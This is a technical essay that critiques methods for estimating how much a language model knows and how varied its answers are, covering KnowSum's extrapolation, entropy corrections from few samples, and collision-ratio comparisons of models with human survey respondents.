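KnowSum, short for knowledge summation, is a method for estimating how many facts of some type a language model could list, including those it hasn't yet given. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied it to nine models, using a smoothed Good–Toulmin sum to estimate how many new facts would appear in a further sample a hundred times as large as the first. The models were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, two sizes of LLaMA 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have superseded all nine, so the study is now more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to the models.

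### From lists of theorems to an estimated total

The five steps of KnowSum are to generate, verify, cluster, tabulate and extrapolate. To generate theorems, Li and colleagues sent each model the same prompt 30,000 times at temperature 1, asking for 20 theorem names each time. For diseases, they asked 3,000 times, for 50 names each time. They discarded any name without a match in an outside source, which was Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki for theorems and the Disease Ontology, a medical catalogue, for diseases. Names that led to the same page or entry counted as one kind, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem". They then tabulated how many kinds appeared once, twice and so on.

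The last step predicts how many new kinds would appear in t times as many further items. The prediction is h_1·f1 + h_2·f2 + … + h_k·f_k, with weights

h_s = −(−t)^s · P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s)

Here Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) is the number of heads in k tosses of Efron and Thisted's coin, so this is Efron and Thisted's version of the smoothed sum. Li and colleagues set t to 100 throughout and chose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing predictions on held-out data. Adding the prediction to the number of kinds seen gives the estimated total. The number seen divided by this total is the seen knowledge ratio, which they interpret as the share of a model's knowledge that has already appeared. They conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge.

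A language model can produce an unlimited number of strings, but verification limits how many count. The reference sources contain 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name and 11,872 human diseases, so the number of kinds has a ceiling and invented theorems are excluded. Some entries that aren't theorems still pass, and Mistral's eight most frequent "theorems" include "List of Theorems", with 574 appearances, and "Theorem", with 279. Verification also doesn't give each model its own definite total, because all nine would reach the same ceiling after enough untruncated sampling. Their totals can differ only because they refer to a particular horizon.

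### A reversed ranking

The table shows the results for theorems and the estimated totals under a wider criterion that also includes laws, lemmas, conjectures and eight other types of mathematical statement.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Seen share | Estimated total, wider criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 2,410 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 1,703 |
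| LLaMA 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 2,645 |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 2,640 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 2,481 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 1,385 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 293 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 478 |

ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues present this reversal as a main finding and consider it plausible because ChatGPT-4o had more training data. But ChatGPT-3.5 had more theorems at every frequency they plot, including more singletons. The two models gave similar numbers of valid names, so ChatGPT-3.5 probably also had the larger missing mass and would have stayed ahead for some time if sampling had continued. The reversal comes entirely from the later terms of the estimator's sum, which alternate in sign.

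Those terms have very large weights at t = 100. The next table lists the weights for k = 8, the setting used for both ChatGPT models.

| Times a theorem appeared | Weight at t = 1 | Weight at t = 3 | Weight at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −5.7 | −26.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 52.4 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −9.2 | −65.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 52.0 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −3.1 | −25.9 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
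| 8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The reversal could easily be due to chance. A theorem that appeared three times adds 52 to the estimate, and one that appeared four times subtracts 65. If a single theorem had appeared three times instead of four among some 500,000 names, the estimate would have been 118 higher, nearly as much as ChatGPT-4o's lead of 125. With only ten theorems at each count from one to eight, the variance formula of Orlitsky and colleagues gives a standard error of about 6 at t = 1, 50 at t = 3 and 330 at t = 100.

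Some of the published totals contradict each other. The wider criterion accepts every theorem, so its total cannot be smaller than the total for theorems alone. But for DeepSeek the wider total is 203 and the theorem total is 241, and for Gemini they are 478 and 515. The estimate for Mistral is 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all types. For Qwen, the estimate is 95 unseen diseases of particular body parts but zero unseen diseases of all types. Because that last estimate is exactly zero, the sum probably came out negative and Li and colleagues replaced it with zero.

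The samples also differed in size. The counts and percentages that Li and colleagues report for the most common names under the wider criterion imply about 17,000 valid names from Mistral and about 570,000 from DeepSeek. Claude's most common theorem appears 5,008 times, which suggests that only about 5,000 of its responses were counted. For names, a horizon of t = 100 therefore means 1.7 million more from Mistral and 57 million more from DeepSeek. Mistral's 753 theorems from a far smaller sample are much stronger evidence of variety than the ranking by seen theorems suggests, and rarefaction to a common size would have shown this.

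### Checked at three, reported at a hundred

Li and colleagues tested their predictions by shuffling the responses, treating a half, a third or a quarter of them as the sample, and predicting how many new theorems or diseases the rest contained. Over 100 repetitions for each fraction, the predictions closely matched the true numbers. This is good evidence that the predictions are reliable for horizons up to t = 3. Vipulanandan and colleagues also found smoothed sums reliable over short horizons, of at most a tenth of the sample. In their 144 simulated settings, the smoothed and plain Good–Toulmin sums performed about equally well and much better than the jackknife.

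None of this supports t = 100, which is far beyond the log n limit, since the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. Li and colleagues could have tested this horizon with the data they had by using 297 of the 30,000 responses to predict the other 29,703. That test would have used a small sample but the right ratio.

Results at short horizons also give little guidance on which k to use at long ones. Suppose a model never repeats itself, so every kind in any sample is a singleton. At t = 3, the correct prediction is three new kinds for each kind seen, and the sum gives 2.5 with k = 6, 2.7 with k = 8 and 2.8 with k = 10. At t = 100, the correct prediction is 100, but the sum gives 5.8, 7.7 and 9.5. So k has little effect at the horizons the hold-out test can check, but it largely determines the headline figures. Orlitsky and colleagues' rule for this coin sets k to half the base-2 logarithm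 of nt²/(t − 1), rounded up. This gives k = 13 for 600,000 theorem names, which is outside the range that Li and colleagues considered.

The KnowSum study justifies t = 100 by noting that the estimates stop growing at around t = 80. The formula levels off for any data, so this plateau doesn't show that the models are running out of theorems. As t increases with k fixed at 8, the weights approach the signed binomial coefficients 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1. With these weights, the sum is the eighth-order jackknife, an estimator of total richness that does not depend on t. Even for a model that never repeats itself, the estimate with k = 8 would level off at nine times the number of kinds seen.

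### Why so many models had shown 23%

The study also includes two open-ended tasks that measure the diversity of answers without verifying them. Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to describe one application of language models, and another 1,000 times to describe the job a language model might dream of having. They converted each answer to a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and grouped answers whose vectors were closer than a threshold. The threshold was the median distance from an answer to its tenth-nearest neighbor, pooled across the models.

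The number of kinds seen varied widely between models. For dream jobs, LLaMA 3 3B gave 770 kinds, ChatGPT-4o 409, Claude 133, DeepSeek seven and Gemini three. But every model except DeepSeek and Gemini had a seen share between 21% and 24% on both tasks. Li and colleagues see this as a common tendency of language models to produce only a modest part of what they could generate.

There may be a simpler explanation in the weights. If a sample consists only of singletons, the prediction is h_1 times the number of kinds seen, so the seen share is 1/(1 + h_1), regardless of the model or sample size. At t = 100 this share is 20.4% for k = 4, 14.7% for k = 6, 11.6% for k = 8 and 9.5% for k = 10. If a model never repeated itself, the sample would contain about 1% of the kinds the model would produce by that horizon.

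A biomedical question-answering task in the same study shows the effect almost perfectly. Li and colleagues gave each model 340 questions with extracts from the relevant papers. For each correct answer, they credited the model with all the subject keywords that librarians had attached to those papers. The last column of the table shows the formula's result if every keyword is a singleton.

| Model | k | Keywords seen | Published total | Total if all were singletons |
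|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 8 | 2,351 | 19,965 | 20,340 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 8 | 1,850 | 15,733 | 16,006 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 8 | 1,928 | 14,270 | 16,680 |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 8 | 1,653 | 14,199 | 14,301 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 630 | 6,596 | 6,597 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 1,585 | 10,710 | 10,771 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 2,023 | 17,230 | 17,502 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2,290 | 19,744 | 19,812 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 2,222 | 14,898 | 15,100 |

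Eight of the nine totals are within 2% of the singleton value, and Mistral's differs only by rounding. Each total is the number of keywords seen multiplied by a constant that depends on k. The choice of k changes the ranking. The study collected 2,222 keywords from Gemini and only 1,850 from ChatGPT-3.5, but ChatGPT-3.5 has the higher total because its k was 8 and Gemini's was 6. With k = 8, Gemini's total would have been about 19,000. The keywords also come from papers the experimenters supplied, so the total describes the set of questions more than anything stored in the model.

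For the two open-ended tasks, the appendix lists k = 6 for every model. The singleton share would then be 14.7%, and 23% would reflect a mixture of singletons and repeated kinds. But Gemini's dream-job result conflicts with that setting. Its answers fell into three kinds, with an estimated total of ten. At least one of the three must have been very common, so at most two could have contributed to the sum. With k = 6, one singleton gives a total of 8.8 and two give 14.6, and no other combination comes close to ten. With k = 4, two singletons give 10.8, which becomes ten if Li and colleagues rounded down, as they seem to have done for Mistral's keywords. One singleton with k = 8 gives 10.7, which would also fit.

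If k was 4, the puzzle mostly disappears, because the shares of 21% to 24% are then all just above the singleton value of 20.4%. Li and colleagues tried other clustering thresholds, and the shares of the top six models stayed between 20% and 25%. A stricter threshold splits answers into more singletons and moves the share toward the singleton value, so a minimum of about 20% fits k = 4 better than k = 6. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes the 23% look like a product of the formula.

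Even with k = 6, we would learn little about the models from the figure. A sample in which 70% of the kinds are singletons and the rarer kinds follow a power law would give a share of about 23%. For that sample, Eriksson's power-law formula gives a seen share of 4% at t = 100, and Chao1 gives at most 30%. The KnowSum share is also less sensitive to differences between samples. As the proportion of singletons rises from 60% to 80%, it falls by less than a third, from 28% to 20%, while the power-law share falls by more than half, from 6% to 2.5%.

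The raw counts are more informative than the totals here because every model gave the same number of answers. They range from three kinds of answer to 770, which is a real difference in diversity, subject to errors in clustering. The study doesn't show that preference tuning caused this difference, because all nine models were instruction-tuned or commercial and there were no base models for comparison.

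### Twenty names from one response

KnowSum treats each theorem name as a separate draw, but names in the same response depend on each other. The prompt asks for a varied list, so a model rarely repeats a theorem it has just named. ChatGPT-4o gave the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 responses, which is 5.6% of its valid names. If the names were independent draws at that rate, about a third of the lists would have lacked it, but nearly every list included it. A list of 20 also limits any one name to a share of about 5%, however likely the model is to give it, so the counts understate how heavily the model concentrates on its most likely names.

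Rare names probably appear together too. A response that discusses knot theory may contain several theorems that no other response mentions, and these would look like several independent pieces of evidence about unseen theorems when they are only one. This problem is worse for the keyword counts, because a single correct answer adds all the keywords of a group of papers.

Ecologists handle such data by recording only whether each species is present in each sampling unit, such as a trap or a plot. They call this incidence data, as opposed to abundance data, which counts individuals. *Inventory statistics meet big data* points out that abundance data can always be converted to incidence data, but generally not the reverse. The conversion is useful when the number of individuals is misleading. *Estimating species richness using environmental DNA* uses incidence data because the amount of a species'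 DNA in a water sample does not show how many fish there are.

The standard estimator for incidence data is Chao2. It has the same form as Chao1, but with counts of sampling units:

S + ((m − 1)/m) · Q1²/(2·Q2)

Here m is the number of units, Q1 is the number of kinds found in exactly one unit, and Q2 is the number found in exactly two. Like Chao1, this estimator gives a lower bound on richness. *Fauna used by rural communities surrounding the protected area* applies it to a situation very similar to KnowSum's. The researchers interviewed people in Brazil about the animals they knew and treated each interview as one unit, however many animals it included. For theorems, each response would be one unit, so m would be 30,000.

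If no response repeats a name, then Q1 equals f1 and Q2 equals f2, and Chao2 gives almost exactly the same figure as Chao1. KnowSum's estimate wouldn't change either, because it depends only on the counts and on t. The main difference is in the uncertainty, which should reflect 30,000 independent responses rather than 600,000 names. An evaluator can measure this uncertainty by resampling whole responses. Li and colleagues' hold-out test similarly assigns whole responses to one part or the other. The ratio Q1/m is the expected number of new names in the next response.

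Repeats within a response change the estimate. ChatGPT-3.5 gave the Pythagorean theorem 32,631 times in 30,000 responses, so some lists must have included it more than once, perhaps under different names. A rare theorem that appears twice in one list and nowhere else is a doubleton if we count names, but belongs in Q1 if we count responses. Moving that one theorem from the doubletons to Q1 raises the estimated total by 34 under KnowSum's weights for k = 8.

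Smoothed sums also work with incidence data. Orlitsky and colleagues prove guarantees similar to their usual ones, assuming that each kind appears in a sampling unit independently of the others. A fixed-length list breaks that assumption because including one name leaves less room for the rest. Eriksson's results for samples that arrive in sets still apply, with a limit of 20 names per set.

*A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* treats 492 entire studies as sampling units and warns that incidence-based estimators assume similar effort per unit. Studies of different sizes may not meet this assumption. Responses to a fixed prompt come closer, although verification leaves some lists shorter than others. *Estimating T-cell repertoire diversity* reports that Chao2 estimates for viral and microbial data still depended on sample size, as did those from the other estimators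 it tested. Treating the response as the unit corrects for the dependence among names, but it does not make it safer to extrapolate far beyond the sample.

### Prompts, temperature and later uses

The estimated totals also depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues' main theorem prompt asks for variety and for less commonly known theorems. Removing these instructions, or asking for 10 names instead of 20, generally lowered both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Longer lists probably help because a model that avoids repeating itself must move on to less common names.

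Sampling settings had a similar effect. Li and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.7 and 1, with and without top-p sampling at p = 0.9. Both the number seen and the estimated total were highest at temperature 1 without top-p sampling, so the main experiments used those settings. Changing the prompt or the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so an estimate of everything the model knows should stay the same, apart from error. KnowSum's totals do change, so they are better understood as predictions about one prompt under one set of sampling conditions.

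Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and that the method works only for knowledge that comes in countable, verifiable items. In a talk about the study, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li (2025) lists other open questions, including what to do if the total grows over time and how to recognize a singleton when the items are code snippets or proof techniques. Li also asks whether researchers could use such estimates to decide when they have collected enough data. That would require predicting only a short way beyond the sample, where the evidence for these estimators is much better.

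Several of the same researchers have since used the estimator to choose worked examples for a prompt. *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts candidate examples into groups by the model's internal representations of them. It then favors sets of ten examples with a high estimated total of seen and unseen groups, also taking into account an existing selection method's score. This raised accuracy by up to 6.2 percentage points on tasks that involve classifying users' requests. On three reasoning tasks it helped Qwen2.5 7B in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 12.5 points, but each task had only 40 test questions, so 12.5 points is five questions. The selection depends only on how candidate sets compare with one another, so these gains do not validate the size of KnowSum's totals. When nearly every group in a set of ten contains just one example, the estimated total is close to a fixed multiple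 of the number of groups, and choosing the highest total mostly means choosing the most varied set.

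## Diversity from a few answers: entropy and collision estimates

KnowSum's totals depended heavily on kinds missing from its samples. An evaluator who only wants to know how varied a model's answers are can avoid much of this difficulty by estimating entropy or the chance that two answers match, because unseen kinds affect both much less than they affect richness. These two measures underlie the Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2.

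Worst-case results on sample size show a similar pattern. With k possible kinds, estimating Shannon entropy to a fixed accuracy takes a number of answers proportional to k/log k, according to *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026). *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (2014) showed that the order-2 measure needs only a number proportional to the square root of k. For 10,000 kinds, ignoring constant factors, entropy takes about 1,100 answers and order 2 takes 100. Richness also needs at least k/log k answers, according to a result cited in *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026). Unlike entropy, it also requires every kind to have some minimum probability. Among whole-number orders above 1, order 2 needs the fewest answers. Order 3 needs k to the power 2/3, and the limit of very high orders, which depends only on the most probable answer, needs k·log k.

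### Semantic entropy from ten answers

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure a language model's uncertainty. Researchers use it to flag answers that a model may have made up, because a model with no reliable answer to a question often gives one with a different meaning each time. The method samples several answers to one question and uses a small language classifier to group those that imply each other. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the groups' probabilities, so its exponential is the order-1 Hill number with meanings as the kinds.

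Most studies use about ten answers per question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measures how much entropy estimates fall short with so few answers and proposes a correction. It also estimates the semantic alphabet size, the number of distinct meanings the model's answers to a question could have.

Suppose ten answers have six meanings, of which one appears four times, one twice and four once each. The plug-in estimate of entropy treats the observed proportions as the true probabilities. Here it gives 1.61, equivalent to five equally common meanings. The estimate is too low on average because it gives missed meanings no probability and divides their share among the seen ones. With ten answers, it cannot exceed the natural logarithm of ten, or 2.30, even if the model has 50 equally common meanings and a true entropy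 of 3.91.

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published a correction for ecologists in 2003:

H = −Σ C·p·ln(C·p) / (1 − (1 − C·p)ⁿ)

Here p is a meaning's share of the sample, C is the Good–Turing coverage, and the sum runs over the meanings seen. Multiplying p by C leaves room for the missing mass. In the example C is 60%, so each singleton's probability falls from 10% to 6%. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this reduced probability appears at least once in n answers. For the singletons it is 46%, so each counts about 2.2 times to make up for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed. The corrected entropy is 2.18, equivalent to 8.9 equally common meanings instead of five.

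McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of categories that the sample contains, but Good–Turing estimates the share of probability that those categories hold. Like Schmitz and Rahmann, they divide the observed number of categories by the Good–Turing estimate. Here, dividing six by 60% gives an alphabet size of ten, which is below even Chao1's lower bound of about 13. The confusion does not affect the entropy estimate when the alphabet size comes from Good–Turing, because dividing six by ten gives back the 60%. The follow-up by McCabe and Huang defines coverage as one minus the missing mass.

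### When every answer is different

If all ten answers have different meanings, the Good–Turing coverage is zero and the Chao–Shen formula becomes zero divided by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine the formula with a second count of meanings, taken from a graph. Each answer is a point in the graph, and the link between two points is stronger when the classifier is more confident that the two answers imply each other. The count is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the points are. It equals the number of groups when they are cleanly separated and can be fractional when answers partly overlap.

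The hybrid estimate of alphabet size is the larger of the Good–Turing and graph counts, or the graph count alone when every answer is a singleton. For the hybrid entropy, C in the Chao–Shen formula is the observed number of meanings divided by this estimate.

This makes the formula computable for ten different answers, but it adds little information. The graph count cannot exceed the number of answers, so C is at least 100% when all ten answers differ, even though the Good–Turing estimate is zero. Only the denominators then raise the estimate above the plug-in value. For any graph count from five to ten, the result is equivalent to between 34 and 37 equally common meanings, which is a reasonable default guess. Ten different answers are strong evidence against a model with only 15 equally common meanings, which would produce such a sample about 2% of the time, but they provide little evidence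 for distinguishing 1,000 meanings from 10,000.

### How much the correction helps

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so they compared each ten-answer estimate with the semantic entropy of 100 answers, calculated from the model's probabilities for them. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 contain questions with one correct answer, while BioASQ contains biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers. POTATO has 131 questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. The table gives the mean squared errors for Gemma 3 and the averages over all five models.

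| Data set | Gemma 3, plug-in | Gemma 3, Chao–Shen | Gemma 3, hybrid | Five models, plug-in | Five models, Chao–Shen | Five models, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and data set. For Gemma 3 on BioASQ, the typical error fell from about 1.34 to 0.83, which means the estimated effective number of meanings was off by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.8. This is a large improvement, but the estimate for any single question is still rough.

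The 100-answer reference is also a plug-in estimate, so it is somewhat low too. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that, well before 100 answers, each additional ten added little information. Simulations avoid this bias in the reference because the true entropy is known. McCabe and Huang drew ten items from each of 72 artificial distributions. When there were more than ten equally common kinds, the average root-mean-square error was 1.39 for the plug-in estimate and 0.73 for Chao–Shen. Their own estimator, SENECA, reduced it to 0.49 by choosing a missing mass that matches the one expected under its estimated probabilities. With ten kinds or fewer, the plug-in error was only 0.33, so the corrections matter mostly when there are more kinds than answers.

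The correction sometimes makes the estimate worse. On three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 gave a very rare second answer within the first ten samples, and the hybrid entropy was about ten times too high. If a meaning with a true probability of 1% appears once in ten answers, the plug-in entropy is 0.33 and the Chao–Shen entropy is 0.53, but the true entropy is 0.06.

Grouping errors also affect the estimates. When McCabe and colleagues checked their classifier against a human annotator, the classifier's groups separated about 11% of the pairs of answers on questions where the annotator had put every answer in one group. Correcting for unseen meanings can't fix these errors, and answers wrongly left in groups of their own make the correction larger.

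### Detecting wrong answers

Better entropy estimates help much less with detecting wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. They ranked eleven methods over all models and data sets, with 95% intervals for the ranks. The graph count and a more complex method called kernel language entropy both ranked between first and third. The hybrid alphabet size ranked between first and fourth, and the hybrid entropy was fourth or fifth. Plug-in entropy, Chao–Shen entropy and the plain number of meanings were all between seventh and eleventh. Most of the hybrid's success may therefore come from the graph rather than Good–Turing.

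Later tests gave similar results. In McCabe and Huang's comparison, the graph count ranked first and the hybrid entropy second. Chao–Shen, SENECA and three other entropy estimators beat the plug-in method but scored within 0.0006 of one another. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Unseen Mass* that the hybrid alphabet size from ten answers differed from the 100-answer count by 3.1 meanings on average, compared with 3.7 for the plain count. But plug-in entropy detected wrong answers slightly better than their improved estimator, scoring 0.705 against 0.694. Such small differences are hard to interpret because the same table lists another version of plug-in entropy, with the same definition, at 0.649.

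The weak link between accuracy and detection is unsurprising, because varied answers can all be correct, as with the Beethoven question, and a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. When Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions, all ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of the questions. For those questions, the plug-in and Chao–Shen entropy estimates are both zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. An estimate of zero also doesn't show that the model has only one answer, because a model that says something else a quarter of the time will still give ten matching answers in about one of every 18 samples of ten.

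### The chance that two answers match

The order-2 measure needs no correction for unseen kinds. It is computed from the collision probability, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all kinds. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair matches with this probability because its two answers are independent draws. The expected fraction of matching pairs therefore equals the collision probability. Some pairs share an answer, which affects the variance of this fraction but not its average.

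In the example of ten answers with six meanings, the meaning that appears four times gives six matching pairs and the one that appears twice gives one. Seven of the 45 pairs match, so the collision estimate is 15.6%, equivalent to 6.4 equally common meanings. Squaring the sample proportions instead gives 24%, equivalent to 4.2 meanings. The 24% is too high because it also pairs each answer with itself, which guarantees ten matches among 100 pairs.

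An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If six possible answers had true probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the collision probability would be 24%, and an estimate from ten answers would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Averaging over 100 such prompts would reduce the error to one point. Summing the squared sample proportions would instead give 31.6% on average, however many prompts the evaluator used. The evaluator has to average the estimates before converting to an effective number, because a sample with no matching pairs would give an infinite effective number.

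Ten answers are too few when matches are rare. With 1,000 equally common kinds, only about 4% of ten-answer samples would contain a match. But doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the required sample grows only with the square root of the number of kinds.

### Models compared with human respondents

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use collision probabilities to compare models with people. Their collision ratio is

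R = C(model) / C(human)

where both collision probabilities refer to the same prompt. An R of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the people. Values above 1 indicate mode collapse, and values below 1 indicate that the model is more varied than the people.

The first comparison uses the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the international World Values Survey. Skobelev and colleagues divided respondents into demographic groups and kept the more than 34,000 combinations of question and group that had at least 60 answers. They estimated the human collision probability from pairs of respondents who gave the same answer. For the models, they wrote prompts that described a member of the group and listed the possible answers. They then calculated the collision probability directly from the probabilities of the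 answer letters, so the model values have no sampling error.

They then applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, in this case human ones. A second experiment used Python programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs almost never match exactly, so C is the average structural similarity of two programs. To calculate the similarity, divide the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's by the total size of the two trees, then subtract the result from one. The table gives the median ratios. The code results include only problems that each model could be scored on both before and after fine-tuning.

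| Model | General Social Survey, before | World Values Survey, before | Election Studies, before | All three surveys, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

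On the surveys, three of the four starting models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. On code, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so a model can be more varied than people on one task and less varied on another. Part of the difference between surveys may come from their questions. R cannot exceed one divided by the human collision probability. This limit is 2 when people split evenly between two options and 10 when they spread evenly across a ten-point scale. The World Values Survey, which has ten-point scales, gave the highest ratios.

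A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give different answers from people. The smaller Qwen model had the human level of diversity before fine-tuning, but in this and every other starting model, at least 32% of the probability would have had to move to different answers to match a typical group. Skobelev and colleagues prove that, for most models, changing the sampling temperature can produce any collision probability within a wide range. But it never changes which answers are more probable than others, so it cannot correct a model that ranks them wrongly.

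The code results are less certain than the survey results. The comparison includes only programs that Python can parse, which made up 13.5% of the larger Qwen model's outputs before fine-tuning and 89.7% after. The larger model's default settings also included a thinking mode that the smaller Qwen model did not use, so the models' starting ratios can't be compared fairly. Gemma 2 barely improved, going from 1.04 to 0.97.

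Other studies also find that models vary less than people, though they measure different things. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name members of categories such as fruits and gave each model one vote. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people, although the procedures for the two groups were not matched. The figure for models reflects how much they agree with each other, which a ratio for a single model does not measure. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that leading general-purpose models reproduced 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation on behavioral-science tasks, compared with 93% for Centaur, a model for predicting human behavior. The standard deviation also depends on how far apart the answers are, so it can differ from a count of the kinds of answers.

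*CogGym* (2026) likewise found that models' repeated answers varied much less than human answers. It also asked models to predict the distribution of human answers directly. In most experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions were closer to the human distribution than ten sampled answers were. A model may therefore have information about human variety that does not appear in its own answers, and a collision ratio computed from those answers would miss that information.

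### What fine-tuning changes

With more than about 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from that level. On the General Social Survey, the smaller Qwen model's ratio went from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before it recovered. One reason is that a model fitted to few examples gives some answers too much probability and others too little by chance, and when the probabilities are squared, the overestimates add more to the sum than the underestimates subtract. Systematic errors can push the ratio either way. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities, and found ratios above and below 1.

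The human reference for the surveys includes respondents whose answers were in the training data. Limiting the reference to respondents used in neither training nor the checks during training gave final medians of 1.03 to 1.08, so memorizing those answers does not explain the result.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference in collision probability. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution p to the model's distribution q, which is how much more surprising human answers are on average under the model's probabilities than under the true ones. The bound is

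|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats a pair of answers as a single draw. The chance of a match can differ between two sources by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. For two independent answers, the KL divergence is twice that for one, so the chance of a match differs by at most the square root of the KL divergence for one answer.

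A model that fits human answers well enough must therefore have nearly the right collision probability, but the bound is loose. After full fine-tuning on the surveys, median KL divergences were between 0.012 and 0.045, which would allow gaps of 0.11 to 0.21, but the median gaps were only 0.02 to 0.03. For long answers, the bound is usually uninformative because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens totals 1, and the bound then allows any collision probability.

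None of these experiments test preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so more data from people should bring its answers closer to theirs. Preference tuning usually trains the model towards its starting distribution with extra weight on high-reward answers. That target may be more concentrated than human answers, and more preference data would not necessarily remove the difference. Skobelev and colleagues discuss this possibility but did not test it. All four of their models were already instruction-tuned, and without the corresponding base models we cannot tell which stage of training raised the ratios on the surveys.

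### Rare kinds barely register

These measures give rare kinds little weight, so they are unsuitable for finding rare behavior. Suppose a model has a collision probability of 24% and an entropy of 1.61, and then gains a dangerous kind of answer with a probability of one in ten thousand. The collision probability falls to 23.995%, and the effective number of kinds at order 1 rises by less than a tenth of a percent. An evaluator would not notice the new kind even from a perfect estimate of either figure. Ten answers have only a 0.1% chance of containing it, and a million would contain about 100 examples.

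## Comparing 27 models at equal coverage

Each short answer in those studies belonged to a single kind, but an essay about the Berlin Wall makes dozens of claims. An evaluator may therefore want to count the different claims a model makes across many essays on the same subject. Wright, Masud and colleagues measured this for 27 models in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (first posted in October 2025 and since revised). They reduced the samples to equal coverage and then compared the samples' Hill numbers of order 1.

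The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families and were released between late 2022 and August 2025. Wright and colleagues chose 30 general topics, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and 125 people and events from 12 countries. They combined every topic with the same 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered all the prompts from memory and again with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program adds passages from a web search to the prompt. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to split the roughly 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, or about 8,400 for each combination of model, topic and setting.

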